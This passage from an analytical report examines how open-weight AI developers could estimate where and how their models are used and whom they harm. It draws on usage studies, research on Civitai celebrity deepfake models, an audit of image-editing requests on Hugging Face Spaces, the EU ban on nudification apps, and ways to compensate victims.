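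The observed share of use is probably highest for very large models. Few organisations own the hardware to run a model with a trillion parameters, so a handful of hosts may account for most of its use. A developer that gets figures from all of them could estimate use by country and sector within a fairly narrow range. The developer is very unlikely to manage this for a small model that runs on a laptop.

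### When independent sources agree

Agreement between sources is useful when their errors have different causes. Seven countries are among the top ten both for OpenRouter's tokens and for exposed Ollama machines: the United States, China, Germany, South Korea, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom. OpenRouter relies on billing addresses and the Ollama scan on the location of machines, so a fault in one method is unlikely to explain the same result in the other. These countries are therefore probably important centres of AI use or infrastructure. The sources differ on each country's share, however. China has about 6% of OpenRouter's tokens and 30% of the exposed machines.

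Sources can also agree because they share a bias. OpenRouter, Hugging Face downloads and discussions on model pages all overrepresent programmers. If all three suggested that a model was used mainly for coding, its developer would learn little about the nurses who use it through a hospital's own software.

The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many users are missing from both. Suppose a survey identifies 200 companies that use Heron, and a search of job advertisements identifies 150, with 30 companies on both lists. The survey found 30 of the 150 companies identified from advertisements, or one in five. If it also found one in five of all companies that use Heron, there are about 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 320 companies, or about 32% of that total, so about 680 are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking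 some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a company's chance of being on the other. Secretive companies break that assumption, since a bank that won't answer a survey probably won't name its model in an advertisement either. The estimate would then be too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how much each company uses Heron, so the 680 missing companies could account for nearly all of Heron's requests or hardly any.

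### Why hosted developers can publish usage studies

Anthropic and OpenAI have published far more detailed accounts of how people use their models. Anthropic's study of a million Claude.ai conversations compares each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age population, which shows where use is high for a country's size. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to classify more than a million messages without anyone reading them. More than 70% of messages by mid-2025 were unrelated to work, and only 4.2% were about programming. For about 130,000 users, the researchers also compared messages with occupation data, which they could see only as group totals.

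That 4.2% is far below programming's share on OpenRouter, which had passed half of all tokens by late 2025. The two figures don't conflict, because the first counts messages from people using a consumer app and the second counts tokens from customers who are often software developers. Either would be badly wrong as an estimate of programming's share of AI use in general.

Both hosted studies use a nearly complete list of the conversations on the service being studied, which an open-weight developer lacks. Researchers can draw a random sample from this list and calculate how far the sample is likely to be from the truth. They also know which conversations they excluded. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, excluded business accounts, so their results describe consumer use of ChatGPT. For that population, the observed share is close to 100%, so the formula gives a very narrow range.

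Nobody has a list of the machines that hold downloaded copies of Llama, so Meta can't sample their conversations at random. Volunteers could donate conversations, and a developer might learn a lot from them. But even a million donated conversations would not show how the volunteers differ from other users, and people with the most confidential work would be the least likely to take part.

DeepSeek could publish a study like OpenAI's only for its own services, which would leave out the company in Minsk.

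## Finding affected people who are not users

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT drew on nearly complete records, but those records describe only the people who typed the messages. Suppose Heron's developer somehow had a log of every request to every copy of the model. In one request, a recruiter asks Heron to rank 400 job applicants. The log contains one user and perhaps 400 CVs, but it doesn't show whether the recruiter followed the ranking or whether anyone missed an interview because of it. In another, someone asks it to write a polite message from a bank about a blocked card. The log doesn't show who received the message or whether they lost money.

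Even the person who wanted the output may be missing from the log. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes "bounties" on Civitai, a hub for image models. People who lacked the time or skill to make an image could offer to pay whoever made it for them in virtual currency, which cost one dollar per 1,000 units. Neither the buyer nor anyone shown in the image sent a request to a model.

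### Listing roles before looking for evidence

A developer can start with one use of its model and list everyone involved: who runs the model, who asked for the output, whom it is about, who receives it, and who gains or loses from it. It can then work out where each person would leave a trace. For example, if an accountant in Lisbon uses the model without telling her client, the client might complain to her, to her professional body or to the tax authority, but would be unlikely to write to the model's developer.

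| Affected person | Where to look | Why there may be no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shown in a generated image | Complaints to hubs and police, platform audits, surveys | The person may not know that the image exists |
| A job applicant | Complaints to the employer or a regulator, court cases | The employer may not disclose that it used a model |
| A patient | Hospital incident reports, evaluations of the service | Staff may record the mistake as a human error |
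| A target of fraud | Bank and police records, security companies' reports | The message doesn't reveal what wrote it |
| Someone who gains from a service | Evaluations of public services, surveys | People rarely report that something worked |

A court can order a company to disclose which model it used, which few complainants could find out on their own. But cases are slow, and many people with a good claim never bring one. Security reports tend to be better at describing how a fraud worked than who its victims were. An evaluation of a public service can find benefits as well as harms if someone plans it before the service starts and records what happens without the model. If a developer sets up a complaint address before release, most people who use it will already know which model affected them.

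### The deepfake study

Altered image models are a useful test of this approach because their public pages often name the people they depict. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all the models they had examined with this tag were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people.

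The search returned 34,439 models, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since Civitai's launch in November 2022. The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About 80% were adapters, and many uploaders said they had needed as few as 20 pictures of the person. Not all of the people depicted were celebrities. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

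The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models depicting identifiable people depict women, comes from a different sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Flux or Stable Diffusion (Stability AI's family of image models) in their names. They removed rarely used models and plain copies, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people.

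This figure does not cover all 34,439 models, because the researchers did not label each one individually, but the other evidence is consistent with it. In the larger collection, 6,883 models had the tag "female" and 99 had "male", while most had neither. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women.

In the labelled sample, 35% of the Flux models on Civitai depicted identifiable people, compared with 11% of the Stable Diffusion models. The Flux figure covers only reasonably popular adapters whose names mention Flux, but Black Forest Labs, which develops Flux, could have worked it out from the same pages without any logs.

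Hawkins and colleagues could not count the people depicted, because several models may show the same person. They also could not count the images made, because someone who downloads a model may make thousands of pictures with it or none. Their data leave out models that people trained at home and never published, which probably include most models of classmates, colleagues and former partners.

The study also can't show how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Only 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. Their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), calls the models "intended for the creation of non-consensual, sexualised images of women". That is clearly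 true of some models, but the tags don't show that it is true of all. The people depicted can also be wronged by models that produce nothing sexual, and the researchers found no mention of consent on any of the Hugging Face model cards they examined.

### What changed after the study

Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The researchers expected all the models in their study to disappear from the site.

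Civitai's users organised to save the models before the deadline and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues had found just under 200 there, counting only the more popular Flux and Stable Diffusion models. Anyone who repeated their Civitai search after the ban would find a steep fall and could wrongly conclude that people had stopped using these models. The re-uploaded copies also start with a download count of zero, which hides the models' earlier popularity.

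The EU has also banned "nudification" apps, which generate a nude image of a real person from an ordinary photograph. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the ban, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider may not offer an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also may not offer one that foreseeably produces such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

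The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this ban applies to open-source systems, which the Act normally exempts. The same text exempts individuals from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal. Someone who makes such images at home may therefore fall outside the ban, although national criminal law may still apply. Developers are also least able to observe this kind of use.

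It is too early to judge the ban's effect. A day after it began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. If those sites close, that will be good evidence that the law works against websites, but not that people have stopped running similar models on their own computers.

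### What people asked an image editor to do

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) wrote *Unmoderated by Design* for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology companies. They studied Spaces, pages on Hugging Face where anyone can run a model in a web browser. They set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people typed. Each user received an error message instead of an image, and the researchers stored no accounts or IP addresses.

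In one week they collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in an uploaded picture. Women were the target in 95% of those cases, and 6.7% of the sexual requests concerned a minor.

Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. The deepfake study found mainly well-known people because it searched for a "Celebrity" tag, and because strangers are more likely to download a model of somebody famous. An image editor can work from a single photograph of anyone. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, also describes targets widening from celebrities to ordinary people. A developer that relied on hub pages alone would misjudge who is at risk.

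Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces for sexual content. That seems too strong, since people who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers could not tell whether ten requests came from ten people or one. Some users may also have come to an unfamiliar free tool because a mainstream one had refused them. The researchers also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Their figures are good evidence about these Spaces in that week and leave little doubt that the demand exists, but they can't be applied to image editors in general.

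### Incident counts and the missing denominator

Unlike most evidence of harm, the audit has a denominator, the total number of requests. Without a denominator, a count of harms can't be turned into a rate. Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remains limited.

Incident databases mostly collect individual cases. *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers the whole AI Forensics audit, which involved hundreds of requests. A news story about one fake picture of one pupil could also produce one entry. The number of entries may therefore rise because journalists have become more interested, or stay level while the number of victims doubles.

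To estimate a harm rate from reports, one would need two more quantities:

harms per use = reports ÷ (share of harms that lead to a report naming the model × total uses)

Suppose a database contains 12 reports of harm that name Heron. The total number of harms would be 1,200 if one in 100 leads to such a report, and 120,000 if one in 10,000 does. If total use is between 10 million and a billion requests, the rate could be anywhere from about one harm per million requests to 12,000 per million. Heron's developer should report the 12 cases as observed and the rate as unknown.

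The share of harms traced to a particular model is often close to zero. A victim who finds a fake picture online can't see which model made it. Someone may have made it on a rented machine, using one company's base model and a stranger's adapter. Casper and colleagues point out that such long supply chains make it hard to determine who is accountable for a harm. The methods for tracing derivative models require access to the suspected model or a surviving watermark, and a victim usually has neither. Police who seize the offender's computer have a better chance, because the model may still be on it.

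Researchers can avoid some of these problems by surveying the public. Hawkins and colleagues cite one survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. Such surveys measure the share of people who report an experience, and they can reach victims who never complained. But neither percentage is the share of teenagers who are victims, because respondents may only have heard about or seen an image. Hardly any respondents could say which model somebody had used.

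A harm rate is easiest to measure within one organisation. Suppose a hospital uses ClinicHelper, the fine-tune of Heron, to summarise patients' records. If doctors check 2,000 summaries chosen at random and find a serious mistake in 14, the rate is 0.7%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.4% to 1.2%. This rate covers patients who never used the model themselves. It may not hold in another hospital, where the records and the staff's habits differ.

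### People who gain without knowing it

Benefits are even less likely than harms to be recorded in a database. Most people whose medical reports pass through India's Aarogya Setu 2.0 app probably don't know that Google's Gemma helps process them. An evaluation of whether patients are better off would have to compare similar patients with and without the new feature, and measure something that matters to them, such as how often a record contains an error or how soon a doctor finds an old test result.

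The AI Forensics audit itself provides a smaller but better documented benefit. Bouchaud and Semenzin used Gemma 4 to sort the 1,081 requests so that their colleagues would have less abusive text to read. They checked part of the output by hand but don't report how accurate it was. They also used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to review the code of nearly 500 Spaces, and found that 3% checked the images they produced and none checked what users submitted.

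Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. Women and children whose pictures people upload to such tools could benefit, although they never used Gemma and most will never hear of the audit. How much they benefit depends on what the authorities do next. Gemma's contribution was modest, since the team could have done the sorting with another model or, more slowly and unpleasantly, by hand.

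### Comparing open models with the alternatives

Some of the harm would also have happened without open models. People made fake intimate images with Photoshop long before image generators existed, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. Hosted models can produce them too. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove xAI's chatbot Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. A developer could fairly object to a report that blamed open weights for every deepfake. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that open models add beyond what existing technology already allows.

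The objection is right that added harm is what should be measured, but it doesn't show that the added harm is small. Suppose people make 1,000 abusive images with open models in a month. Without those models, they would have made 400 of the images with a hosted model and 100 with Photoshop, and would not have made the other 500. Open models then added 500 images, so both critics who counted all 1,000 and a developer who counted none would be wrong.

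Three kinds of data would help to replace these invented numbers:

- How often each tool produces the image when someone asks, and how much time, money and skill it takes. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave one simple request, with an AI-generated picture of a person, to the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, and seven complied. Researchers could run the same test on hosted editors within days.
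- How many people each tool harms over the same period. Police and victim support services could record the tool whenever they learn it, though they often won't.
- What people do when a tool disappears. Civitai's ban was a chance to measure this, by counting new images on the forums where they circulate before and after it. The re-uploads to Hugging Face would have blurred the result.

The existing evidence suggests that open image models add substantial harm. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux came out. The total rose, so people don't seem to have merely switched from Stable Diffusion. But these figures count uploaded models rather than the images made with them, and better training tools may have contributed to the rise. The researchers also write that filters make such images harder to create with closed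 models. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models, during the study, so a test by someone with no stake in the result would be useful.

Open models may add little to some other harms, such as fraud, because a fraudster can get a convincing email from almost any chatbot by claiming to work for a bank. But fraudsters who send thousands of messages a day might still prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

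### What a developer can offer someone who has been harmed

Suppose a woman discovers that someone used a downloaded image model to make a fake intimate picture of her. The model's developer can't delete the picture, disable the copy of the model that produced it, or identify the person who ran it.

If someone has published an adapter that depicts her, the developer can still ask the hub to remove it, and can search for re-uploads under other names. If the model has a watermark, the developer can check the picture for it and give her a written result for the police. If the request went through a host that the developer has a contract with, the developer can ask the host to preserve its records and close the account. The developer can also log her complaint and publish the number of such complaints each year.

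She could write to the hub herself. Both Hugging Face and Civitai let people request removals at the time of the deepfake study. But this puts the burden on the person depicted, who first has to learn that the model exists. In July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the AI Forensics findings. In the letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how a person can notify the company that a tool on its site produced intimate images of them. She also asked how Hugging Face, the operator of a Space and the developer of the underlying model divide responsibility for preventing misuse. Most victims probably don't know the answers either if her staff could not work them out.

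European law requires less of a developer after release if it can't reach the copies. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that corrective measures must be reasonable given the particular system and how the provider released it, and gives open-source releases as an example. That is fair for recalls, but it makes safeguards before release more important. Much will depend on what counts as "significant technical modification". If adding a small adapter file counts, a developer could argue that it isn't responsible for most deepfake models. If it doesn't, the developer may have to show that its safeguards still work with common adapters, which would be difficult.

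In other cases, affected people are better off first contacting an organisation other than the developer. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant and a hospital can correct a patient's record, whatever model they used. The developer can help by publishing the model's known weaknesses. An applicant's lawyer could then find out, for instance, that the model ranks CVs in Portuguese less reliably than those in English. A fraud victim needs the bank to stop the payment, and the developer can do little to help with that.

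Compensation is harder because a victim who can't show which model produced an image is unlikely to win damages from its developer. Developers and hubs could instead pay into a common fund for people depicted without consent, which would not require proof about any particular copy of a model. A careful developer might object to paying for harm done with a careless rival's model. Charging each developer according to how much people misuse its model would address this objection, but nobody has those figures. A flat fee, or one based on revenue, would be cruder but much easier to collect.
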